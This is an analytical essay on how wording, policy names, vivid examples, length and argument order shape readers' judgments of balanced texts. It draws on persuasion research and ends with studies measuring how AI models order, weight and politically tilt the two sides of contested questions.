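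These results seem to conflict with an experiment that Druckman published in 2004, but both findings can be true. He gave people several equivalence problems, including the disease problem, and found that the framing effect shrank and often disappeared when people also read the opposing description. Suppose that people rate a treatment 5 on a seven-point scale after reading only the positive description and 3 after reading only the negative one. If the negative description has a lasting effect and the positive one doesn't, ratings fall to about 3 among people who read the negative description second and stay at about 3 among people who read it first. The framing effect has then disappeared and order makes no difference, but both groups still rate the treatment as if they had read only the negative description.

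Kühberger's result supports giving both figures in the turnout example. But if readers see non-voting as a loss, "9.3% did not vote" may stay in their minds more than "90.7% voted", whichever they read first.

### What the two cases cannot cancel

The frames discussed so far each belonged to one side. A balanced answer also contains wording that both sides share, such as the question at the top, the name of the policy and any description of the facts before the arguments. The framing in this shared wording has no opposing frame to compete with it, unlike the framing in each side's arguments.

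Even the experiments on competing frames contain such words. Sniderman and Theriault's respondents weighed free speech against the risk of violence at a rally by a "hate group". A question about "a controversial political group" might have produced higher support in every condition. Similarly, "managing urban growth" is a planner's phrase, and a builder might call the same proposal a ban on new housing. The frames competed within descriptions that the researchers had already chosen.

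A question's verb can affect people's answers as much as its nouns do. In 1941 Donald Rugg compared answers to two versions of a question about public speeches against democracy. Of the people who gave an opinion, 75% said the United States should not allow such speeches, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Forbidding something means not allowing it, so the 21-point gap comes from the wording. "Forbid" sounds harsher, which apparently makes some people who would not allow such speeches reluctant to say they should be forbidden.

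The names of policies can have larger effects. Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey in the United States has asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Roughly two in ten say the country spends too little on welfare, while about six in ten say it spends too little on assistance to the poor. The terms overlap enough for a writer to use either as a heading, though they are not strictly equivalent because "welfare" brings particular programmes to mind.

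In *Public Attitudes Toward Social Spending in the United States*, Faricy and Ellis (2014) described social programmes that were the same except that the government delivered the benefit either by spending money directly or by reducing people's taxes. Support was generally higher for the tax version. Republicans were more sensitive than Democrats to this difference, so describing a housing subsidy as a tax break will move some readers more than others. Democrats reacted more to information about who gained. Support for a tax programme dropped when people learned that it mainly benefited the better off.

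That last result suggests that adding the facts a name leaves out is a partial remedy. It does not make the name neutral, but it gives readers something else to judge by. Firm opinions also protect readers. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) asked Americans whether they thought that "global warming" or "climate change" had been happening. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to "global warming" and 60% to "climate change", while among Democrats the figures were about 87% and 86%. The two questions differ in meaning, since a climate can change without getting warmer, but Democrats evidently had a settled view that covered both.

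An experimenter can't detect the effect of a shared description just by reversing the order of the two sides. Suppose half of readers would support a policy under a plain description, a favourable name adds 6 points, and the two sides' cases cancel exactly. Support is then 56% whichever side comes first, so *D* is zero and the answer seems unbiased. The experimenter can detect the 6-point effect only by giving some readers the same answer with another name for the policy.

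The sum is correct only if the name keeps its full effect after readers have gone through both cases. Detailed arguments could leave the name with little effect, as firm opinions do. Or the name could bias how readers interpret each argument, which would increase its effect. In experiments that vary a name, readers usually give their opinion straight away, and experiments that vary the arguments usually keep the name fixed, so they don't show which happens.

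### Assisted dying or assisted suicide

One dispute in which each side has its own name concerns laws that let a doctor prescribe a drug with which a terminally ill adult can end their life. A balanced answer might begin in either of these ways:

> Should assisted dying be legal?

> Should assisted suicide be legal?

Supporters generally prefer the first term, which uses "dying". They argue that the patient is already dying and can choose only how it happens, and the word implies this. Opponents generally prefer the second, which uses "suicide", because they think a society that tries to prevent suicide should not help some people commit it. The word also puts the practice in a category that most readers already regard as a tragedy.

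Polling suggests that wording matters. In 2013 Gallup asked Americans whether doctors should be allowed to "end the patient's life by some painless means", and 70% said yes. When the question was whether doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide", 51% did. Both questions concerned patients with an incurable disease, but the second also specified that they were in severe pain, which should have raised support. The first question also gave the doctor the larger role of ending the patient's life. It did mention a request from the family, which may have reassured some people, but the 19-point gap is still hard to explain without the word "suicide".

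Official sources disagree about whether to call the practice suicide, so a writer who defers to one of them still adopts one side's language. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act states that actions taken under it do not count as suicide or assisted suicide. The American Medical Association's ethics council considered the alternatives in 2019 and kept "physician-assisted suicide", which it judged the most precise term despite its negative connotations.

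Compromise names also have problems. "Medical aid in dying" is popular with American supporters, but opponents object that it describes hospice care equally well. "Physician-assisted death" avoids the word "suicide", but it doesn't make clear whether the patient or the doctor performs the final act, which is the difference between this practice and euthanasia.

The writer could drop the name and describe the practice: "Should doctors be allowed to prescribe a lethal drug to terminally ill adults who ask for one?" This is more informative and probably the best option for a reader new to the subject. But supporters might prefer "medication" to "a lethal drug", and opponents might point out that "who ask for one" assumes the request is free of pressure, which they doubt. "Allowed" also invites a milder response than "forbidden" would. The writer still needs a shorter name for the practice in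 later paragraphs.

A writer could also use both names. "Assisted dying, which opponents call assisted suicide" makes the first name seem ordinary and the second partisan. "Assisted dying, or assisted suicide" is more even, although one name still comes first. The writer could instead use each side's own name in the paragraph that gives its arguments, which would set the names against each other as the arguments are. This would settle the naming in most of the text, but not in the heading.

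## Vivid examples, length and the number of arguments

A writer also has to decide how much detail to give each argument. In the compulsory voting answer, the story of the cleaner in Sydney made the opponents' argument about penalties both longer and more vivid. Researchers have mostly studied vividness and length separately, and they know far more about vividness.

### Why a story might outweigh a statistic

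In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people's judgments more than abstract information does. They reasoned that vivid material attracts attention, and that people think about it more, go over it again in their minds and recall it more easily afterwards (as listed in Smith and Shaffer, 2000, *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*).

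Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. This usually works, since common things tend to be easier to recall, but anything else that makes an example memorable also raises the estimate. A reader who remembers the cleaner may therefore overestimate the very small risk of a conviction.

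Freling (2014) describes a strong version of this view, in which a single anecdote can overwhelm contradictory statistics from many more cases. But people may neglect statistics for reasons other than dullness. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank mention the conjecture that people use a general figure only when they see it as causally relevant to the case at hand. If that is right, a writer should explain the conviction rate, for example by adding that people with a valid reason for not voting pay nothing, instead of making it more colourful.

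The early experiments did not support Nisbett and Ross very well. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed them in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Case histories often influenced people more than statistics did, but the two differ in content as well as in vividness. When experimenters kept the content the same and added pictures or concrete wording, they usually found no difference.

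Taylor and Thompson thought that laboratory experiments might hide the effect of vividness because participants have nothing else to attend to. Outside the laboratory, people have many distractions, and a vivid message might be more likely to get their attention. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting some listeners attend to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message persuaded these listeners less than the plain one.

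Writers may trust vivid examples because they seem to work. Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues reported in 1988 that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, although those messages did not change their attitudes more. An editor who finds a vivid example powerful has therefore learned little about how it will affect readers.

### What the experiments average out to

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. Vividness shifted attitudes toward the message's position by *d* = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and intentions to act by *d* = 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56). A *d* of 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid version would agree more than a random reader of the plain one about 59% of the time.

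These averages are probably too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They describe their findings as unchanged, which is true of statistical significance but not of size. They also noticed a lopsided pattern that can arise when small studies get published only if they find large effects. Their test for this fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but with so few studies the test could easily have missed a real bias.

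The individual results vary widely. For attitudes they run from −0.46, where the vivid version did worse, to 1.82. Blondé and Girandola looked for features of the experiments that might explain the variation:

- Effects on both attitudes and intentions were larger in experiments where participants recalled more of the message, but only eight and four experiments had measured recall.
- Effects on attitudes were larger where the message led people to think more favourable thoughts, in the six experiments that counted them. The total number of thoughts made no difference.
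- Effects on attitudes were larger by 0.41 for pleasant topics, such as a product for sale, than for unpleasant ones, such as a disease. This gap is bigger than the average effect itself.
- Effects on intentions were larger among older participants, in six experiments.

Experiments that differ in one of these respects probably differ in others too, so the comparisons are only suggestive. The averages also provide almost no evidence about political questions, because 34 of the 37 experiments that measured attitudes concerned health or consumer products.

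The result on favourable thoughts fits an older theory. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued that vividness can help a message, harm it or do nothing, depending on how favourable the information is that comes to the reader's mind. They developed the idea in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) to explain why so many experimenters find no effect. The theory allows for opposite reactions to the cleaner. One reader might imagine her in court and turn against compulsory voting, while another might wonder why she didn't just reply to the notice with a reason and conclude that the law is lenient.

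### Details that distract

Smith and Shaffer thought the mixed results might depend on whether the vivid details support the argument. In their first experiment, 45 students read messages about smoking, drinking and weight. The plain version explained that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used a supporting detail, "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other used an unrelated image, reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with supporting details and 4.2 from each of the other two.

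The second experiment tested attitudes. Its 288 students read either strong or weak arguments that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. The version with supporting details described the people behind the threats as pimply pranksters. The version with conflicting details described them as "foaming martyrs", which could make a passenger want to hear about every threat. The table gives the students' average agreement on a scale from 1 to 9.

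| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, supporting details | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Vivid, unrelated or conflicting details | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

The last column indicates how carefully students weighed the arguments, because careful readers should respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. Compared with the plain version, unrelated or conflicting details lowered agreement with the strong arguments by 0.48 and raised agreement with the weak ones by 0.41. In a balanced text, details like these could make a strong case and a weak one seem closer in strength.

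Smith and Shaffer's evidence for harm is thin, though. The difference between strong and weak arguments shrank by 0.89 compared with the plain version, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.9. This is consistent with the paper's text, which reports the result as non-significant, but the letters in its results table mark it as significant. The harm was clear only among students who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for a difference between the two vivid versions is stronger. Students distinguished significantly more between strong and weak arguments with supporting details than with the other details.

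Blondé and Girandola did not confirm that matching vivid details to the arguments matters in general. Across 31 experiments on attitudes, the effect of vividness was only 0.09 larger when the details matched, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39. That interval includes both no difference and a difference larger than the average effect of vividness, so the question remains open. Their test also left out Smith and Shaffer's direct comparison between matching and other details, because they classified that experiment only as one with matching details.

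### A vivid case against a plain one

In nearly all of these experiments, people read a message with one point of view. In a balanced answer, one side's case can be vivid and the other's plain. Experiments on the effect of this difference seem to be rare, and the clearest are mock trials.

In a 1980 study by Reyes, Thompson and Bower, participants read arguments about a man charged with drunk driving. Half read vivid arguments for the defence and plain ones for the prosecution, and the other half read the reverse. According to *Holy Guacamole, That Was Persuasive!* on publicdefenders.us, one plain argument for the prosecution was that the driver had knocked over a bowl as he left a party. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white shag rug.

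Vividness did not affect participants' judgments immediately after reading. When they returned 48 hours later, those who had read the vivid defence were more likely to acquit. They remembered about as many arguments as the other group, but a larger share of those arguments were vivid. The example of the cleaner might therefore have no effect on a reader's immediate view of compulsory voting, but still make the reader lean toward the opponents two days later.

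This design roughly doubles the measured effect of a vivid passage. If a vivid case moves readers *v* points toward its side, the group with the vivid defence moves *v* points toward acquittal and the group with the vivid prosecution moves *v* points toward conviction, so the groups end up 2*v* apart. Halving the result of such an experiment gives an estimate for the cleaner's story, where only one paragraph changes.

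In 1986, Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis used a custody dispute to test whether memory causes the effect. Participants heard arguments for and against Mrs Johnson's fitness as a mother, with vivid but irrelevant details on one side only. According to *Boost Your Credibility in Court*, one unfavourable argument concerned her son's scrape, which a nurse had to clean, and the vivid version added that the nurse spilled red antiseptic on her uniform. The vivid version of a favourable argument about the boy's hygiene mentioned a Darth Vader toothbrush. People judged Mrs Johnson a more suitable parent when the vivid details accompanied the favourable arguments.

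If memory causes this effect, people who remember more of one side's arguments should also favour that side, and the difference in memory should account for the difference in judgment. Blondé and Girandola report that vividness changed both what people remembered and how they judged, but they found no statistical connection between recall and the effect on judgment. This counts against the availability heuristic as the explanation. Participants may have formed their opinions while listening (online processing), so that what they could recall later no longer mattered.

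Another possibility is that details make an account more believable. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave people a lawsuit over a car that had hit a pedestrian, with conflicting eyewitnesses on the two sides. The relative detail of each side's testimony influenced how credible people found the witnesses and how they divided the blame. This is partly reasonable, since a witness who remembers small details may have had a good view. It is not reasonable when the account is about an invented cleaner with two jobs, because the writer made up those details.

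An advertising study suggests that vividness may matter more in balanced texts than in one-sided ones. *Spokesperson Fame and Vividness Effects in the Context of Issue-relevant Thinking* (1994) found that, among people who thought carefully about an advertisement, vivid wording had an effect when evenly matched brands competed but not when there was no competitor. Perhaps a minor feature can decide the choice when the substantial points are evenly balanced, as MacInnis and colleagues suggest for name order among voters torn between two candidates. If so, average effects from studies of one-sided messages understate the effect of a vivid passage in a balanced answer.

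Brands and court cases differ from a policy question like compulsory voting. In each of these experiments, people judged a product or a person they had never heard of, so the vivid details did not have to change an existing opinion.

### More words and more reasons

The cleaner's story also added 39 words to the opponents' paragraph. A writer can lengthen a case by using more words for the same reasons or by giving more reasons, and readers may respond differently to each.

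In 1985, Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler compared concise and wordy versions of the same arguments about protecting the environment. People who knew little about the subject agreed more with the wordy version, while people who knew more paid attention to the quality of the arguments. The first group seems to have used length as a rough sign that there was a lot to be said for the position, a rule of thumb some psychologists call "length implies strength".

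Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found a similar division in 1984 when they varied the number of arguments. In a preliminary test, students read three strong arguments, three weak arguments or all six. Students who were not affected by the issue agreed most with the six-argument message, even though half its arguments were weak. Students who were affected found six arguments no more persuasive than the three strong ones. In the main experiment, which used three or nine arguments, the number of arguments again had more influence on students who were not affected by the issue, while quality had more influence on those who were.

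Weak extra reasons help persuade inattentive readers but don't sway attentive ones. Other researchers have found that they can do harm. In 2012, Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz asked people to judge penalties for littering. People rated a $750 fine plus two hours of community service as less severe than a $750 fine alone. They appear to have averaged the two parts of the penalty instead of adding them up.

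Averaging has an odd consequence for balanced texts. Suppose a reader rates each argument from 0 (strongly against a policy) to 10 (strongly for it). The reader's own opinion starts at 5 and ends at the average of that 5 and all the ratings. Strong arguments for the policy rate 9, weak ones for it rate 6, and strong arguments against it rate 1.

| What the reader has read | Final opinion |
| --- | --- |
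| 3 strong for | 8.0 |
| 3 strong for, 3 weak for | 7.1 |
| 3 strong for, 3 strong against | 5.0 |
| 3 strong for, 3 weak for, 3 strong against | 5.3 |

The weak arguments lower support in a one-sided text but raise it in a two-sided one, where the opposing arguments have already pulled the average down to 5 and even a weak supporting argument scores above that. If the reader instead scores each side separately and then compares them, the supporters' case averages 7.5 rather than 9, and the opponents come out ahead because they have three equally strong arguments and no weak ones. Whether adding weak arguments to one side of a balanced answer helps or hurts that side may therefore depend on whether readers average all the arguments together or compare the two sides.

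Repeating a point is different from adding one, and Chong and Druckman's weak frames gained little from repetition. It also matters who supplies the reasons. Michaela Wänke and colleagues reported in 1997 that people liked a BMW less after an advertisement invited them to think of ten reasons to choose it than after it asked for only one. Ten reasons are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there are few. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined experiments on ease of recall and found a medium-sized effect on judgment, though allowing for publication bias reduces it by up to a third. They also doubt that the feeling of ease fully explains the effect. A balanced answer gives readers the reasons, so this difficulty would arise mainly for those who try to recall a long list.

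The largest body of research on quantity concerns the amount of evidence in a message. This differs slightly from the number of arguments, because a writer can add evidence for a claim already made. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, calculate from 31 results with 4,697 participants that more evidence increases persuasion, with an effect size of *r* = 0.225. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.46, a larger effect than Blondé and Girandola found for vividness.

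### An average effect and a dependable one

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices that a writer of a persuasive message might face, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The average effects ranged from about zero to 0.287, with a median of *r* = 0.10. This equals a *d* of 0.2, which is small by convention.

They also asked how much the effect of each choice varies from one use to the next. A confidence interval shows only where the average effect lies, and with enough studies it becomes very narrow, even if the choice helps in half of them and hurts in the rest. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the result of the next similar study 95% of the time. It stays wide if results truly differ between messages, however many studies there are.

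| Choice | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics instead of a story | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 |
| Narrative instead of non-narrative | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Vivid instead of plain | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Strong instead of weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More instead of less evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The confidence interval for vividness runs from 0.090 to 0.210, so vivid messages almost certainly do better on average in studies like these. But the prediction interval extends well below zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that the vivid version would do worse than the plain one about one time in six. Adding the cleaner's story would therefore probably help the opponents, but it could hurt them.

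The first row of the table also counts against the claim that anecdotes generally overwhelm statistics. Statistics had a slightly larger effect than anecdotes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These studies compared messages that used anecdotes with messages that used statistics, so they do not show what happens when a reader meets an anecdote and a contradictory statistic together.

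Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include both positive and negative effects. Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under one particular condition, such as a certain kind of audience or topic, 97% of the intervals included zero. They acknowledge that researchers may not have identified the right conditions yet.

The amount of evidence is one of the two exceptions. More evidence should help a message in nearly every use, although sometimes only slightly. In a balanced answer, giving one side three studies and the other side only one is therefore a bigger concern than giving one side a colourful example. However, the calculation comes from messages that argue for a single position, and evidence for the other side might weaken the effect.

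Small and variable effects are also hard to study. An experimenter needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *r* = 0.10, but the median study in the review had 161. Most experimenters compare just one vivid passage with one plain passage. Even a large experiment of that kind can establish only what those two passages do. To find out how vivid examples affect readers of balanced answers, researchers would need to test many pairs of passages on many questions.

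## How AI systems order and weight the two sides

An AI model may arrange the two sides differently each time someone asks, so researchers must collect many answers to see whether the arrangements favour one side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did this with the list of arguments that includes those on compulsory voting.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used a list of 28 contested topics, such as school uniforms, cannabis and gun ownership. A professional debater had written 243 short "key points" on them, 127 for and 116 against. The researchers turned each topic into a question, for example "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and put it to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They collected five answers for each combination of topic, model and word limit (50, 100, 150, 200, 1,000 or none), 6,720 in total. The two Google models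 refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 answers to analyse.

The instructions required simple language and no first person, but they didn't require both sides. On average, 16% of the words in an answer stated a position, ranging from 10% for Grok 4 to 23% for Qwen3.7-Plus, so some answers were not balanced.

### Measuring emphasis

The measures are easiest to follow in a single answer. This one, on whether to introduce compulsory voting, is invented and has 46 words:

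> Citizens have a right not to vote. Compulsion also brings in uninformed voters who choose at random. Some argue that voting is a duty, but a forced duty means little. Compulsory voting makes the electorate more representative and gets people interested in politics. Reasonable people disagree.

An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, records whether the answer asserts each key point on the list, raises it only to dismiss it, or leaves it out. The judge then assigns the answer's words to the key points they express. When two points share words, as they share "Compulsory voting" here, each point gets half of them. Connecting words, hedges such as "some argue" and arguments missing from the list don't count toward any key point.

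| Key point | Side | Verdict | Words | Share of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right not to vote | Against | Asserted | 7 | 15% |
| Uninformed or random votes | Against | Asserted | 9 | 20% |
| Abstaining expresses a preference | Against | Left out | 0 | 0% |
| Not everyone is able to vote | Against | Left out | 0 | 0% |
| Obligation to vote | For | Dismissed | 4 | 9% |
| Better representation | For | Asserted | 6 | 13% |
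| More interest in politics | For | Asserted | 6 | 13% |

*Coverage* is the share of key points that the answer asserts, here 4 of 7, or 57%. To score a model, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count how many of its five answers assert each point, then average over points and topics.

*Elaboration* is the number of words a key point receives divided by the length of the answer. The supporters' points and the opponents' points each total 16 words, or 35% of the answer.

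*Position* is the side of the first argument the answer raises. Here the opponents come first.

*Assertion asymmetry* is the change in the split between the sides when dismissed points no longer count. A full word count gives each side 16 words, a difference of 0. Without the four words that make the dismissed point about duty, the supporters have 12 words and the opponents still have 16. The difference is then 4/28 of the combined words, a shift of 0.14 toward the opponents.

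Measuring *priority* requires many answers, because it depends on which arguments a model keeps when it has less space. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan place each key point in one of four tiers, using only answers with limits of 50 to 200 words. The counts in the third column are invented.

| Tier | Rule | Answers (of 5) asserting the point at 50, 100, 150 and 200 words | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
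| Core | At least 3 of 5 at every limit | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3 |
| Contextual | At least 3 of 5 at some limits but not all | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Marginal | Asserted at least once, but never by 3 of 5 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Absent | Never asserted | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

To compare topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan label the two sides politically. On the social axis, the libertarian side favours personal freedom and the authoritarian side favours order, tradition or collective authority. On the economic axis, the left favours a larger role for the state and the right favours markets. Nineteen topics have a social label and nine have an economic one, with two topics having both. Compulsory voting has only a social label, with support labelled authoritarian and opposition labelled libertarian.

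A model's *tilt* shows which side's key points get more weight. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe it as an average in which one side counts as positive and the other as negative. Judging by the values they report, it amounts to

tilt = (*L* − *A*) / (*L* + *A*)

where *L* is the total weight of the libertarian points and *A* that of the authoritarian ones, or left and right on the economic axis. The list has slightly more libertarian and left points, so a model that treated all points alike would score +0.04 on the social axis and +0.06 on the economic one.

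### Which way the answers leaned

The table gives the average over the eight models, with the lowest and highest model values in brackets. Positive numbers favour the libertarian side or the left. Elaboration, position and assertion asymmetry come from the longer answers (those with a limit of at least 150 words, or no limit).

| Measure | Social axis | Economic axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority tilt | +0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | +0.18 (0.09 to 0.24) |
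| Elaboration tilt | +0.23 (0.15 to 0.32) | +0.31 (0.16 to 0.44) |
| Opens on the libertarian side or the left | 62.5% (55.1 to 67.6) | 57.3% (52.3 to 61.1) |
| Assertion asymmetry | +0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | +0.03 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Every model gave more words to libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and more to left-wing arguments than to right-wing ones. An elaboration tilt of +0.23 means the libertarian side got roughly 61% of the words about the two sides' key points, compared with 52% if a model had treated every point alike. On the economic axis, the left got about 65%, compared with 53% under equal treatment.

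The openings were closer to even. Models dismissed the argument they opened with in 9.6% of answers that opened on the authoritarian side, compared with 2.0% of those that opened on the libertarian side. The figures were 5.4% for the right and 2.4% for the left. Excluding dismissed openings raises the libertarian share of openings to about 64% and the left's share to about 58%.

A model can look fair when judged by which side it presents first, but less fair on another measure. Of the eight models, Gemma 4 had the most even openings on the social axis, at 55.1% libertarian. Its assertion asymmetry on that axis was still above average, because the arguments it raised only to dismiss were disproportionately authoritarian.

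The economic results are less secure, particularly for Grok 4. It opened with the left side 52.3% of the time and Qwen3.7-Plus did so 55.1% of the time, both within the normal variation between runs of an even split. Grok 4's coverage also leaned slightly less to the left than the list of key points does. The paper's claim that every model leans left on coverage, priority and elaboration is true of the raw tilts, but not in every case after adjusting for the list's own lean.

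Shorter answers also cover much less of the debate. Answers of up to 100 words asserted about 29% of the key points on average, and answers of 300 to 500 words asserted about 46%. No model asserted more than 58.4%, even with a limit of 1,000 words. For each model, only 13% to 22% of key points were core, partly because its five answers to the same question often included different arguments.

### How far the results reach

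The study depends on one list of arguments for English-language debate topics, and an argument that isn't on the list counts for neither side. With only nine economic topics, one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the average.

The AI judge seems reliable for most purposes. It agreed with two human annotators 93.5% and 93.0% of the time on whether an answer asserts, dismisses or omits a point, while the annotators agreed with each other 90.5% of the time. When the judge marked a point as dismissed, the annotators agreed only 80% and 82% of the time. Assertion asymmetry depends on these verdicts, so I trust it less than the word counts.

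A larger problem is that the measures do not account for the quality of the arguments. On whether to prohibit women in combat, for example, the list includes the claim that women cannot overcome physical, emotional or mental barriers. A writer who found that claim weak would give it less space, and the measure would record a libertarian tilt, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do not treat the tilts as absolute measures of political bias. They also did not test readers, so the percentages describe only the text.

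The direction of the lean may depend on the task. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise sets of news articles with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. An automatic classifier rated the summaries as more right-leaning than left-leaning for 10 of the models, and found too little centrist content for all of them. Classifying a sentence's politics is difficult, so this is weak evidence for a right-wing lean, but it is a reason not to assume that models lean left in everything they write.

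Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released successors to three of the eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the newer models may order and weight arguments differently.

### Order and emphasis that come from the question

Some of the lean in the openings may come from an English convention rather than from politics. English speakers put the supporting side first, as in "pros and cons" and "for and against", and a model that has learned this convention will usually start with whoever supports the proposal in the question. On six of the nine economic topics, the left supports the proposal. The proposals include subsidies for journalism, space exploration and vocational education.

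Suppose a model has no political leaning but puts the proposal's supporters first in a share *q* of its answers. It then puts the left first in *q* × 6/9 + (1 − *q*) × 3/9 of them. This equals the observed 57.3% when *q* is 72%, which is plausible, so a habit of putting supporters first could explain the whole economic result.

A habit of favoring the proposal's supporters cannot explain the social result. Supporters are on the libertarian side in 10 of the 19 social topics, so the same *q* of 72% would produce libertarian openings only 51% of the time, well short of 62.5%. The habit is also unlikely to explain the extra words that models gave the left, since supporters would need well over 80% of the words on every economic topic. A researcher could measure the habit directly by asking each question in both directions, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" and "Should we keep capital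 punishment?"

Users also choose how a question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models matched pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". All ten models moved toward the side that prefers the term in the question, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

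Changing the term sometimes reversed which side a model supported. Among seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, this happened in 24.0% of pairs with multiple-choice answers and 9.8% with free-text answers. For three closed models, it happened in 7.3% of pairs with multiple-choice answers and 1.2% with free-text answers. The free-text figures are more relevant here because free text is closer to what users normally see. The open-weight free-text figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the answers.

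Questions with a built-in political assumption had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, one immigration question might mention pressure on public services, while its counterpart mentions the contribution to economic growth. Part of this effect may come from answers that agree with the assumption, rather than from a change in the model's position on the policy.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the position an answer takes, not which side it presents first. Their results still bear on balanced answers because, if a model repeats the user's term, someone who asks about "assisted suicide" and someone who asks about "assisted dying" will read the same arguments with different names for the practice.

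### Order that comes from the sources

Many AI systems search for documents before they answer, and the model reads those documents in some order. Order can therefore affect a balanced answer both when the model reads its sources and when a person reads the result.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of article order with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Ma gave each set to Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

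The overviews resembled the first article more than the others. Ma measured this with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context and so can detect paraphrases. An article's score was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when it came first than when it came second or third, and scores for second and third place did not differ reliably. Position accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, depending on the article's stance.

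Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual consistency, showed no reliable effect. Ma suggests that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument without copying its sentences, a pattern that BERTScore would detect more easily. The null results are not strong evidence against an effect, because the analysis compared all the scores together. Comparing each article with itself in different positions would have removed the differences between articles and made a smaller effect visible. The positive result comes from one model and one topic, and it does not show that the overviews opened with the first article's side.

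Huang and colleagues found no effect of order in their news summaries. They put a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first and used five measures of fairness to compare the resulting summaries with those from a random order. None of the 195 tests was significant, and the average standardized difference was 0.06.

This does not directly contradict Ma, because the studies measured different things. A summary can reuse the first article's vocabulary without becoming less neutral in tone or mentioning fewer of the people in the other articles. It is also a little suspicious that none of the 195 tests reached significance. Even if order made no difference, about 10 of 195 independent tests should do so by chance. These tests were not fully independent, but the lack of any significant result suggests that they were not very sensitive.

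In other experiments, models make a decision instead of writing a summary. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models documents on both sides of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and found that documents at the start had more influence than those at the end. Repetition also made documents more persuasive. When all the documents opposed a model's initial answer, the model changed it in 63% to 68% of cases if each document was distinct, and in 70% to 76% if they paraphrased a single one. A model that searches the web may find the same argument on many pages and could give it too much weight because it is repeated.

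*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) reports larger effects when models act as judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed which party won in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. In almost all cases, this was substantially more than the verdicts varied when the models saw no arguments. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in *D* but not in these percentages, so the percentages are not values of *D*.

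Source labels can affect a model's answer more than order does. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) compares the two effects in Gemma 4, using texts that disagree about a fact. On a logarithmic scale, a header's description of a source moved the model's answer about four times as far as reading position did. The effect of position varied at least fivefold with the header's wording and with how much the two texts repeated each other word for word. An experiment with one set of headers could therefore misestimate how much order matters in general.

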